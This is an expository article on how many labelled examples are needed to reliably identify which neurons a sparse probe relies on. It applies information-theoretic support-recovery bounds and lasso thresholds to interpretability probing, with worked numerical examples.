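# Sample-Size Limits on Recovering the Internal Features a Neural Network Relies On

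## Sparse probes and the recovery problem

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a neural network's input from a handful of the network's internal units. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use sparse probes to find where a network holds a piece of information. If three neurons out of ten thousand are enough to tell French text from other text, those three are natural candidates for where the network represents French. Going from a good prediction to a short list of units is a statistical inference from a finite number of labelled examples. Statisticians call the general problem support recovery or variable selection, and they have proved how many examples any method needs to reliably pick the right variables out of many.

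A neural network is arranged in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer before into a new list. A neuron is one position in such a list. It computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a fixed non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every neuron at every token, so a 500-token passage yields 500 activations per neuron. Researchers might also examine attention heads, which move information between tokens, or the features of a learned dictionary. The term "unit" covers neurons, attention heads and dictionary features.

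A probe is a second, much smaller model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the original model as a function f that maps an input to an output, and the probe as a function g that maps the intermediate activations of f to some property z. The experimenter runs labelled text through f, records the activations, fits g to predict the labels from them, and tests g on fresh examples, all without changing f. In a linear probe, g compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights.

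Researchers used probe weights to judge the importance of neurons before the method was called sparse probing. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) fitted a linear classifier to the activations of translation and language models, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and ranked the neurons by the size of their remaining weights.

### The 2023 study

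Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed the current form of the method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 70 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 12,288 neurons in 6 layers. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons in 32 layers, with 16,384 per layer.

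They probed for more than 100 features, meaning properties of the input that most people would recognise. These included the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about named people, such as occupation. They turned each feature into a yes-or-no label. For a property of a single token, each example was one token. For a property of a whole passage, they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage, so each example was one passage. The language task used 28,084 passages, while the task on politicians' party membership used only 3,000.

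The choice of negative examples matters as much as the number. Gurnee and colleagues give the case of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, very few of them concern people, so the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general.

Their central question was which subset of k neurons, out of the p neurons in a layer, best predicts the label. There are "p choose k" such subsets, which for a layer of the largest model means about 134 million pairs and about 10²⁹ sets of eight. Checking them all is infeasible, so the study compared several shortcuts, from ranking single neurons by the difference between their mean activations on positive and negative examples to an exact search that comes with a proof of optimality. All of them started from the 1,024 neurons in the layer with the largest mean difference, and the exact search considered only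 50. The study scored each probe on held-out examples using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it catches).

When the search finishes, the proof of optimality guarantees that no other subset of the candidates fits the sample better, for the chosen loss and penalty. It does not show that this subset is also the right one in the population, which more examples might reveal but more computing would not.

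The method remains in regular use. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applied k-sparse probing to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, and used some of the same concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used the mean-difference rule to score learned dictionaries by their best one or five units on 113 classification tasks.

### The statistical model

Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, gives the standard formulation. There are p variables and n observations. In observation i the variables take the values xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₚ, and the response is

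Yᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₚxᵢₚ + Wᵢ,

where Wᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². All but k of the weights β are zero. The support S is the set of variables whose weights are not zero. A decoder is any rule that takes the data and returns a set Ŝ, and it fails whenever Ŝ differs from S in any element. Recovery is consistent if the probability of failure tends to zero as the sample grows. One more quantity turns out to govern the difficulty: the minimum signal, which is the smallest absolute weight in the support divided by σ. A variable with a tiny weight belongs to the support as much as any other, and it is the one a decoder will miss.

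Wainwright's analysis assumes that the variables are independent standard Gaussians and that every set of size k is equally likely to be the support. Probe labels are usually binary, but the equation above does not produce binary labels. Scarlett and Cevher (2015), in *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models*, allow any probabilistic link between the relevant variables and the response, including a response that keeps only the sign of the noisy sum and the logistic model that most probes fit. Their decoder is given k and the full probability law, and lacks only the support and the particular weights. An experimenter has less information, so any limit on this decoder also applies to an experimenter whose data follow the same law.

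| Quantity | In the statistical model | In a probing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Response | the number or sign Y | the label |
| n | observations | labelled examples: tokens, or passages where activations are averages over a passage |
| p | variables | candidate units: 2,048 to 16,384 neurons per layer in the Pythia models, 1,024 after the first cut |
| k | size of the support | units with non-zero weight in the true relation to the label; the probe's own limit on units is a guess at this number |
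| Minimum signal | smallest non-zero weight, relative to the noise | how much the weakest relevant unit adds to the evidence for the label; unknown in practice |
| Noise | what the variables leave undetermined in the response | wrong labels, borderline cases, information that lies outside the candidate units |
| Design | joint distribution of the variables | joint distribution of the activations, which the network and the choice of texts fix |
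| Decoder | rule that returns a set | the selection method |

There appears to be no published theorem specifically about sparse probes, and the right-hand column is an interpretation. The closest published work is probably *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026), which applies support recovery to tools that explain a single prediction by randomly masking parts of the input and regressing the model's output on the masks. In that setting, the variables are parts of the input, and the explainer chooses the masks. A prober can choose the texts but not the activations they produce, which are neither Gaussian nor independent of one another.

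The text produces both the activations and the label, although the equation may make it look as if the activations produce the label. The mathematics is still valid because it needs only the distribution of the label given the activations. But it means the support is specific to a combination of label, candidate units and population of texts. The support can change if the experimenter adds a layer to the candidates or swaps the negative examples, even if the network stays the same.

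Sparse probing also assumes that k is small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer some support for this. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, although controlling an output is a different task from predicting a label. But when Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that mark false statements, the probes kept improving until k reached about 1,024, where accuracy was 90 per cent. For such a label, identifying a set of eight neurons is of little use. The assumption seems to hold for some labels but not others, and the experimenter does not know in advance which.

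### Predicting, recovering and using

An experimenter who reports a sparse probe may want any of three things: a good prediction of the label, the set of units that truly carry the prediction, or the units that the network itself relies on. A hypothetical layer of five units shows how much these can differ.

Let units 1, 2 and 5 have independent standard Gaussian activations. Unit 3 is a near copy of unit 1, with correlation 0.95, and unit 4 is a near copy of unit 2, with the same correlation. The response is the sum of activations 1 and 2 plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.5, and the label is "yes" when the response is positive. So p is 5, k is 2 and the support is {1, 2}. With unlimited training data, the best linear probe on any pair of units has accuracy ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the probe's weighted sum and the response.

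| Units in the probe | Units from the support | r² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 85.2% |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 83.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.72 | 82.3% |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 71.8% |

The pair {3, 4} contains no unit of the support, yet its accuracy is within three percentage points of the true pair's. On a test set of 200 examples, the difference between those two accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the wrong pair could easily score higher. Accuracy also doesn't rank pairs by how many correct units they contain, since {3, 4} scores higher than {1, 5}, which contains one correct unit. The pair {3, 4} is almost as good as the true pair for detecting the label, but it is useless for finding which units carry the label.

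The same problem arises with the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. The size of the penalty determines how many variables remain. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) used a simple example to show that the penalty that predicts best includes irrelevant variables with a probability that does not vanish as the sample grows, even when the number of variables stays fixed. Tuning a probe for held-out accuracy therefore optimizes prediction and can fail to identify the right features.

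Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found the problem in a real network. They ranked the 768 dimensions of a multilingual language model's word representations by relevance to grammatical attributes, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and tested each ranking with two classifiers. In about half of the combinations, one classifier using a random or reversed ranking outperformed the other using its own best ranking. The rankings did carry some information, since a given classifier usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse. But a probe's accuracy depends on both the chosen neurons and the quality of the classifier, and a single score does not separate the two.

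The third goal concerns the network itself, and the label alone is not enough to reach it. Suppose the next layer in the example has nonzero weights only on units 3 and 4. The support is still {1, 2}, because the response arises from those units, but setting both to zero will not change the network's output. A perfect decoder with unlimited data would return {1, 2}, the correct support for the label, even though the network does not rely on those units.

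Belinkov attributes this to the procedure itself, in which f and g are trained separately and g is fitted without reference to the task f was trained for. Antverg and Belinkov found that the neurons that encode an attribute and the neurons the model uses for it overlap but are not identical. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that probing should only be used to generate hypotheses about which components matter, and that these should be tested by intervening on the network. The theorems on support recovery concern the second goal. They are relevant to the third only if there is separate reason to think that the units that carry the label are the ones the network uses.

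### Exact and partial recovery

Wainwright counts a decoder as successful only if it recovers the support exactly. If the support has 50 units, a set with 49 of them right counts as a failure, just like a random guess. This standard is too strict for many purposes, since a researcher who wants a shortlist for further experiments can tolerate a few errors. Scarlett and Cevher therefore also analyse a version in which the decoder fails only if it misses more than a set number of relevant variables or adds more than that number of irrelevant ones.

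Reeves and Gastpar (2010) measure the two kinds of mistake as rates in *Approximate Sparsity Pattern Recovery*. The missed detection rate is the share of the support that the selected set leaves out, and the false alarm rate is the share of the selected set that lies outside the support. For the pair {1, 4} in the example, both rates are one half. Reeves and Gastpar prove that if n and k both grow in proportion to p while the signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed, even the best possible decoder makes a constant fraction of errors. This shows that a limit remains even when exact recovery is not required, but the result does not transfer directly to sparse probing, which usually assumes a sparser support than one that grows in proportion to p.

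The relaxation does not help when a probe uses a single neuron. If the support is one unit and the probe selects one unit, the two error rates are either both zero or both one, so the many published claims about "the neuron for" some concept have to meet the exact standard.

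## The lower bound: counting candidate sets and the information in a label

A decoder that recovers the support exactly must identify one set among all sets of the same size, with only the labels as evidence. The number of candidate sets and how far a single label can narrow them down therefore give a lower bound on the number of examples needed. The calculation doesn't depend on the selection method, so the bound also applies to future methods.

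Take a layer of 16,384 neurons, the width of a layer in the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed. If a single neuron carries the label and every neuron is equally likely to be the one, there are 2¹⁴ possibilities, and finding the right one takes the answers to 14 yes-or-no questions, or 14 bits. For a support of five neurons there are about 9.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets, which comes to about 63 bits. A binary label is at best one such answer. With 62 labels there are 2⁶² possible patterns of labels, and for given activations a decoder returns one set per pattern, so it can be right for fewer than half of the candidate sets. The experimenter needs at least 63 labels. (This figure and the others for neurons below come from applying general theorems to a hypothetical layer of independent units.)

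A lower bound of 63 examples is very low, since probing datasets usually have thousands. It assumes that every label provides a full bit of information about the support, which almost never happens. If only 1 per cent of examples are positive, for instance, a label carries at most 0.081 bits, so 63 bits require at least about 780 examples. A label carries far less information still when it depends only weakly on the relevant units. Bounding the sample size in that case requires Fano's inequality, which relates the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis to the information in the data.

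### Fano's inequality

The entropy of an unknown quantity, written H, measures how uncertain the quantity is. If the quantity has M equally likely values, its entropy is log M. The mutual information between two quantities, written I, is the amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. Both are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and in nats when they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

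Suppose the support S is equally likely to be any of the M = (p choose k) sets of size k. A decoder returns an estimate Ŝ, which is wrong with probability Pₑ. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) sets out the argument, which has four steps.

1. Some uncertainty about S remains after the decoder has returned Ŝ. Someone could remove it by asking whether Ŝ is right and, if it is not, which other set is. The yes-or-no answer has entropy at most log 2. The follow-up question comes up only with probability Pₑ and has M − 1 possible answers. So H(S | Ŝ) ≤ log 2 + Pₑ log M.
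2. Before the experiment the uncertainty was log M. The mutual information between S and Ŝ is the difference between the two, so it is at least (1 − Pₑ) log M − log 2.
3. The decoder computes Ŝ from the labels and the activations. Computation cannot create information about S, so Ŝ carries no more of it than the labels do, given the activations.
4. For a given support and given activations, suppose that the labels are independent of one another. Then n labels together carry at most the sum of what each carries alone, which is nI, where I now stands for the information in one label.

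Putting the steps together gives

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (nI + log 2) / log(p choose k).

Rearranging the inequality shows that an error probability of at most δ requires n ≥ [(1 − δ) log(p choose k) − log 2] / I. The numerator grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate sets, and the denominator is the information per label. Most of what follows is about how small this information can get.

The bound still holds when the experimenter chooses each text based on the earlier texts and labels. Scarlett and Cevher show that the information adds up in the same way in this case, so each binary label still gives at most one bit. Choosing texts on which the candidate units disagree might raise I towards that ceiling.

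### One neuron with a weak signal

Suppose again that the support is one neuron, that the activations are independent standard Gaussians, and that the label follows a logistic model in which the log-odds of a "yes" are d times the relevant neuron's activation x. For small d, positive and negative examples are equally common, and the neuron's mean activations on the two classes differ by about d standard deviations. Gurnee and colleagues ranked neurons by this mean difference.

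The probability of a "yes" at activation x is about ½ + dx/4. A coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε has an entropy about 2ε² nats below that of a fair coin. Putting ε = dx/4 and averaging over x, whose mean square is 1, gives the information in one label:

I ≈ 2 × d²/16 = d²/8 nats.

In the logistic model d²/8 is also a strict upper limit, so using it in Fano's inequality is safe.

For d = 0.1 this comes to 0.00125 nats, or about one 550th of a bit. Identifying one neuron among 16,384 takes log 16,384 = 9.70 nats. Dividing 9.70 by 0.00125 gives about 7,800 examples. Fano's inequality with its correction terms, for an error probability of 5 per cent, gives a slightly smaller minimum of about 6,800. The plain ratio is more convenient, and sharper methods give the same ratio for large p.

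The same division for other values gives the following table.

| Gap between class means, in standard deviations | Information per label, in nats | 1,024 candidates | 16,384 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 1,400 | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 5,500 | 7,800 | 11,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.00031 | 22,200 | 31,100 | 44,200 |
| 0.02 | 0.00005 | 138,600 | 194,100 | 276,300 |

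Going from one layer to a million candidates multiplies the number of hypotheses by 61 but the lower bound on sample size by only 1.4, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the count. For a support of five, the information required rises from 63 bits to 93. Halving the gap between the class means multiplies the bound by four. The number of neurons, layers or dictionary features an experimenter searches therefore matters much less than how strongly the relevant one responds. Cleaner labels or better-matched negative examples, if they widen the gap, help far more than a shorter list of candidates.

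A shortlist may not even give the small reduction in the table. Gurnee and colleagues cut each layer to 1,024 neurons before running their searches. The smaller count applies only if the shortlist is made without the labels used for the final selection. Otherwise, the two stages together are one decoder that chooses among 16,384 neurons, and the larger count applies.

We can also read the table in reverse, from the number of examples to the gap. With 3,000 examples, the size of the party-membership task in that study, and a layer of 16,384 neurons, the ratio reaches 1 at a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Under this model, no method could reliably identify a single neuron with a much smaller gap.

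### Why the weakest unit can set the sample size

For supports of more than one unit, the bound so far doesn't account for how the information is divided among the units. Suppose that four of five relevant neurons are strong and the fifth is weak. The labels then carry plenty of information about the support as a whole, so I is large, but nearly all of that information concerns the four strong neurons. Using I in the formula amounts to assuming that extra evidence about the strong neurons could help to find the weak one.

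The remedy is to give the decoder part of the answer. Reveal all but m of the relevant units, together with all the weights, and ask the decoder only for the remaining m. A decoder is free to ignore help, so help cannot raise the lowest achievable error, and any floor for the helped decoder is also a floor for the unhelped one. Information theorists call this a genie argument. With k − m units revealed, p − k + m candidates are left for m places, and the inequality becomes

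Pₑ ≥ 1 − (nIₘ + log 2) / log(p − k + m choose m),

where Iₘ is the information that one label carries about the m hidden units once the others are known. The experimenter has to satisfy this for every m and for every choice of which units to hide. As Scarlett and Cevher remark, it may seem odd that making the problem easier can lead to a better bound. It happens because hiding only the weak units can shrink the information much faster than it shrinks the count.

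Suppose the fifth neuron in the example has weight 0.1 in the log-odds. Counting all the sets gave a lower bound of 63 labels. With the four strong neurons revealed, 16,380 candidates remain for the fifth. Each label provides at most 0.00125 nats of information about which candidate is correct, so the lower bound becomes 7,800 labels.

The true floor is higher, because a weak neuron is harder to find when strong neurons also predict the label. If the strong neurons alone put the probability of a "yes" at q, a label carries about q(1 − q)d²/2 of information about the fifth neuron. This equals d²/8 when q is one half and falls as q approaches 0 or 1. If the strong neurons typically make the label 95 per cent certain, the floor rises to about 41,000. A label that the network represents very cleanly in a few neurons is therefore poorly suited to finding the neurons that contribute less.

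Tolerating an error helps mainly by removing this last requirement. For approximate recovery, Scarlett and Cevher's guide divides the number of candidate sets by the largest number that a single answer can cover. If the decoder is allowed to get one of five neurons wrong, each answer covers 81,896 sets, and the information required drops only from 63 bits to 47. But the decoder can then leave out the weak neuron, so the floor of 7,800 or more no longer applies.

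### Conditions for the linear model

The published theorems mostly concern the linear model, in which the response is a weighted sum plus Gaussian noise rather than a binary label. Write b for the minimum signal, with the noise variance set to 1. Wainwright proved in 2007 that reliable recovery is impossible if

n < C log(p/k) / b²,

where C is a positive constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The result holds for independent standard Gaussian variables, and it is asymptotic: n, p and k may all grow, at any relative rates, and below the threshold the error probability does not go to zero.

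In his proof, Wainwright gave the decoder the information that every weight in the support equals b. The problem is then to distinguish among (p choose k) Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means, and a version of Fano's inequality turns the average distance between them into a bound on the error. He noted that the analysis has some slack because it considers only this restricted problem. An intermediate step has explicit constants and gives a lower bound of about 220 observations for five neurons out of 16,384 with b = 0.1.

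Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008) removed much of the slack in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*. Their theorem covers any design with independent entries of mean zero and variance one, Gaussian or not. Reliable recovery requires n to exceed both

[log₂(p choose k) − 1] / ½ log₂(1 + kb²(1 − k/p))

and

[log₂(p − k + 1) − 1] / ½ log₂(1 + b²(1 − 1/(p − k + 1))),

as well as k − 1. The upper expression counts all the sets, and the lower one comes from revealing everything except the position of the weakest unit.

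The denominators come from bounding the information in a response, which is its entropy minus the entropy of the noise. The Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the response cannot carry more information than a Gaussian of the same variance would. The response's variance is 1 from the noise plus whatever the unknown units contribute.

Which expression is larger depends on the signal. For five neurons out of 16,384 with b = 1, counting all the sets gives a lower bound of 48 observations, and finding the last neuron gives 26. With b = 0.1 the bounds are 1,765 and 1,811, so finding the last neuron now sets the higher bound, even though all five are equally weak. The difference is bigger when the weights are unequal. If four weights are 10 and the fifth is 0.1, the signal has 400 times the power of the noise, and a bound based on total power, like those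 engineers use for communication channels, gives only 15 observations. Finding the fifth neuron still requires 1,811. Wang and colleagues point out that recovery can become arbitrarily difficult even as the total signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit, because one weight can shrink as the others grow. Similarly, a probe can have high overall accuracy without having found all the relevant units.

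Wang and colleagues found that these lower bounds match the sample sizes known to be sufficient, up to constant factors, when kb² stays constant as the problem grows. A gap remained between the two when the support is a vanishing fraction of the variables and kb² grows without limit.

A second theorem in the same paper may matter more for neural networks, where many units are inactive on most inputs. It covers variables that are nonzero in only a fraction γ of the observations, where they are Gaussian with a variance that keeps the overall variance at 1. If γk grows without limit, the zeros don't change the order of the required sample size. If γk tends to zero fast enough, the required sample size rises steeply, because every relevant unit is zero in most observations. For the fifth of five neurons with b = 1, the lower bound rises from 26 observations when every neuron is always active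 to 114 when each is active in 1 per cent of observations, and to about 790 at 0.1 per cent.

### Binary labels, and failure that is nearly certain

Scarlett and Cevher's 2015 paper gives results for binary labels, including for the sign model, in which the response is only the sign of the noisy weighted sum. For weak signals and a support of fixed size, keeping only the sign raises the required number of examples by a factor of only π/2, or about 1.57, because the noise already obscures most of the detail that the sign discards.

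In that regime, again with noise variance 1, a label carries b²/π nats about a single hidden unit with weight b. In terms of the gap d between the class means, this is d²/8, as before. So the figure of 7,800 is the same under the logistic and sign models, at least for weak signals.

Binary labels can be a greater disadvantage when signals are strong, because a real-valued response can carry more and more information as the noise shrinks, while a binary label carries at most one bit. Scarlett and Cevher give a case in which the support is a fixed fraction of the variables and the squared weights are of order (log p)/p. The linear model then needs a number of observations proportional to p, and the sign model needs at least the order of p√(log p). For a sparse probe with a small k and weak units, the factor of π/2 is probably the better guide.

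Their other advance is a stronger result for sample sizes below the lower bound, where Fano's inequality can be very weak. With 32 labels and a support of five neurons, Fano's inequality puts the error probability at 48 per cent or more, which doesn't rule out a method that works half the time. Direct counting does rule it out, because 32 labels can form only 2³² patterns, enough to identify less than one in two billion of the candidate sets. Fano's inequality gives a weaker bound because it uses only the average information in the data.

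Scarlett and Cevher extend the stronger conclusion to noisy responses by using the whole distribution of the evidence. For a particular dataset, the evidence for the hidden units is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed labels given the activations of all the relevant units and their probability given only the activations of the revealed ones. Its average is nIₘ. They show that a decoder can be right only when the evidence is at least about as large as the logarithm of the number of candidates, except with a small probability that the proof bounds. Over many examples, the evidence stays close to its average. So if n is below the floor by any fixed percentage, the error probability tends to one as p grows, whereas a Fano bound shows only that it doesn't tend to zero. The difference matters in practice because an error probability that settles at one in ten billion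 doesn't tend to zero either, but is negligible.

This approach requires working out how much the evidence varies, as well as its average. Scarlett and Cevher did this for the sign model. They also give a general result for any response with finitely many values, which includes logistic regression. However, that result adds a correction to the information per label that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n. At 7,800 examples the correction is at least 0.016 nats, about 13 times the information per label in the weak-neuron example. The general result is therefore too loose to be of much use for weak units at realistic sample sizes.

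### Above and below the floor

All of these bounds average over the possible supports. A rule that ignores the data and always returns neuron 7 needs no examples to be correct when neuron 7 carries the label, but it fails on every other label. The theorems show that, with too few examples, no method can be right for most of the supports the experimenter considered possible. They cannot rule out a correct answer from 500 examples in one particular experiment. A researcher who names a neuron from a sample far below the lower bound may therefore be right, but the labels alone cannot justify the claim.

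Knowledge from other sources can legitimately reduce the sample size needed. If earlier experiments had narrowed the candidates to 16 neurons, the lower bound for d = 0.1 would drop from 7,800 to about 2,200.

Having more examples than the lower bound does not guarantee success either. In the one-neuron example with independent units, a natural rule is to pick the neuron with the largest mean difference in the expected direction. This rule would be right about two times in three with 7,800 examples, and 95 per cent of the time with about 13,000. Even this case is favourable, because an experimenter usually has to guess the size of the support and the form of its relation to the label, and often cannot search every subset. The calculation also leaves out correlations between units, which make the candidates harder to tell apart and increase the number of examples needed.

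The minimum signal, d, is the hardest quantity to supply. The observed mean difference of the top-ranked neuron tends to overestimate it, because that neuron ranks first partly by luck. With 1,000 balanced examples and 16,384 neurons unrelated to the label, the largest difference in either direction would typically be about 0.26 standard deviations. Putting that into d²/8 gives a floor of about 1,100 examples, close to the actual sample size. The same happens at other sample sizes, because the largest chance difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the calculated floor grows along with n. A floor calculated this way will look nearly satisfied even when no neuron is related to the label, so d has to be estimated from examples that were not used to choose the neuron.

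## When recovery succeeds: exhaustive search, lasso and screening

A sufficient condition gives a number of examples that is enough for a particular method to find the right support, whereas a lower bound shows when every method fails. The theory covers some of the methods used for sparse probing much better than others.

### Exhaustive search

The most thorough method fits a least-squares regression on every possible set of k units and returns the set with the smallest squared error. Wainwright proved in 2007 that this search recovers the support reliably if

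n > C max{k log(p/k), log(p − k)/b²},

where b is again the minimum signal with the noise variance set to 1, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The theorem also requires (n − k)b² to grow without limit. It assumes independent standard Gaussian variables and a search that knows k.

The proof compares the true set with each of its rivals.

1. The search fails only if some rival fits the sample better than the true set. Take a rival that lacks m of the k relevant units. Independent units cannot stand in for the missing ones, so the rival leaves at least mb² of extra variance unexplained.
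2. The extra error builds up over the sample, and the rival wins only if chance cancels it. For large n, the probability of this is at most 3 exp(−(n − k)mb² / [12(mb² + 8)]).
3. There are (k choose m) × (p − k choose m) such rivals, one for each choice of which units to drop and which to put in their place.
4. The probability that any rival wins is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For each m, the exponential outweighs the number of rivals once n − k exceeds 12(m + 8/b²)(2 + log(k/m) + log((p − k)/m)).

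The factor m + 8/b² explains why the theorem has two terms. The term k log(p/k) comes from rival sets that miss most of the support, which are extremely numerous but fit badly. The term log(p − k)/b² comes from rival sets that miss a single unit, which are far fewer but fit almost as well as the true set.

For five neurons out of 16,384 with b = 0.1, the expression in step 4 gives about 128,000 observations, while the lower bound was 1,811. Most of the difference comes from loose constants in the proof. Scarlett and Cevher closed the gap for small supports, where their sufficient and necessary numbers agree in the limit, at about 1,950 in this example. With weak signals and binary labels, the two numbers also agree, at π/2 times as many observations. *Sharp Sufficient Conditions on Exact Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Rahnama Rad, 2009) also gives conditions for Gaussian variables that match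 the known necessary ones. *Tight Sufficient Conditions on Exact Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (Kamary Aliabadi and Ba, 2012) reports the same rates, but derives its condition from Fano's inequality, which can only prove necessary conditions.

These are limits for large p. With 1,950 observations, a neuron of strength 0.1 looks only about as strong as the irrelevant neuron that looks strongest by chance. By a rough calculation, a 95 per cent chance of identifying all five neurons correctly requires a little over 4,000 observations.

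Exhaustive search is computationally infeasible, because a computer that fitted a million regressions per second would need about 300,000 years to try every set of five features.

### The lasso

The lasso replaces the search with one optimisation that a computer can solve quickly. It minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found the sample size at which it starts to work for independent Gaussian variables:

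n = 2k log(p − k) + k + 1.

The lasso recovers the support with probability tending to one if the leading term is larger than this by any fixed percentage, λ shrinks at a suitable rate and the minimum signal stays well above λ. If the leading term is smaller by any fixed percentage, the lasso fails with probability tending to one, whatever the value of λ. In simulations with 128 to 512 variables and 200 trials per setting, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted point.

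A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. The penalty shrinks each relevant weight by about λ, so the fit leaves part of the signal unexplained, with variance about kλ². Together with the noise, the leftover has variance kλ² + 1. An irrelevant unit keeps a weight of zero only if its sample covariance with the leftover is below λ. That covariance has a standard deviation of about √((kλ² + 1)/n), and the largest of p − k such values reaches about √(2 log(p − k)) standard deviations. All the irrelevant units therefore stay out if

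n > 2k log(p − k) + 2 log(p − k)/λ².

The lasso keeps the relevant units only if λ is smaller than b. In the best case, it therefore needs roughly 2k log(p − k) + 2 log(p − k)/b² samples, which has the same two components as Wainwright's condition for exhaustive search. The table applies this formula to five neurons out of 16,384 and includes the theorem's small k + 1 term.

| Minimum signal b | Lower bound for any method | Approximate lasso threshold |
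|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,811 | 2,040 |
| 1 | 48 | 122 |
| 10 | 14 | 103 |

With weak signals, the lasso needs only about 5 per cent more observations than the 1,950 at which exhaustive search starts to succeed. The gap widens with strong signals, because exhaustive search then needs fewer observations, while the lasso never needs fewer than about 2k log(p − k). The gap also widens when the support is a fixed fraction of all units. Exhaustive search then needs a number of observations proportional to p if kb² grows without limit, while the lasso needs on the order of p log p. The lasso's guarantee can fail entirely when units are correlated.

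Inactive neurons don't necessarily raise the lasso threshold. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) shows that the threshold stays the same even if the fraction of nonzero entries tends to zero, as long as the fraction shrinks slowly enough.

### L1-penalised logistic regression

Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, analysed logistic regression with the lasso's L1 penalty on the weights. They studied networks of variables with values +1 or −1, where each variable depends directly on at most k others. They regress each variable on all the others and take those with nonzero weights as the ones it depends on directly. For a probe, the label would be one variable and the neurons, recorded as on or off, would be the others.

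The theorem mainly assumes that the relevant variables are not nearly redundant with one another and that the irrelevant variables are not too predictable from the relevant ones (incoherence). If these conditions hold in the population and n exceeds a constant times k³ log p, the method excludes every irrelevant variable and includes every relevant one whose weight is at least of order √(k log p / n). If the conditions hold in the sample itself, k² log p is enough. Ravikumar and colleagues cite a search-based method that needs only on the order of log p examples when k is bounded, but its running time grows as pᵏ⁺¹.

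For a single relevant neuron, the condition on the weight has the same form as the lower bound, with n proportional to log p divided by the squared weight. But with independent units, a weight of 0.1 in the log-odds and 16,384 candidates, the theorem's explicit constants require about 100 million examples, compared with 7,800 for the lower bound. The theorem therefore shows how the required sample size grows, but experimenters cannot use it to plan how many examples to collect.

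### All or nothing

Between too few and enough examples, one might expect the list of selected units to improve gradually. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that in one setting it does not. All k relevant weights are equal, k is well below √p, and kb² is larger than some constant. The critical sample size is

n* = 2k log(p/k) / log(1 + kb²).

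The best-fitting set contains almost the whole support when the sample size exceeds n* by any fixed percentage. If the sample size is below n* by any fixed percentage, no method can recover even a small fixed fraction of the support, and no test does better than guessing at detecting whether the response is related to the variables.

As in the earlier counting bound, n* is the information needed to identify the support divided by the most information one response can carry. A response carries that much only while the support is completely unknown, because partial knowledge makes the next response more predictable and so less informative. If n* responses are just enough, each must have carried the maximum, so the decoder had learned almost nothing about the support until the very end.

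*It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) lists other problems in which researchers have found the same jump, including generalized linear models, the family that contains logistic regression. But the result depends heavily on equal weights. When weights differ, strong units can become identifiable with far fewer samples than weak ones, and real probes are probably closer to this case. Reeves and colleagues also leave the case of weak signals unresolved, such as five neurons with b = 0.1, where kb² = 0.05. Still, the theorem is a reason not to assume that a list from too small a sample is partly correct.

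Inactive units can raise the critical sample size. *The Price of Sparsity* (2025) finds that when each observation involves only some of the variables, recovery by choosing the best-fitting set takes more observations, by a factor of log k divided by the logarithm of the expected number of relevant variables in an observation. If 10 of 100 relevant units are active on a typical input, the factor is 2. The result guarantees recovery of almost all of the support, while the matching lower bound applies to exact recovery.

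### The gap between possible and computable

For strong signals, n* can be far below the lasso threshold. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) compared the lasso with an exact solver on 2,000 variables, 10 of them relevant, and marked the lasso's transition at 152 samples, which is 2k log(p − k). The signal had 400 times the power of the noise, and at that ratio the formula for n* gives about 18 samples. No known fast method closes such gaps in general.

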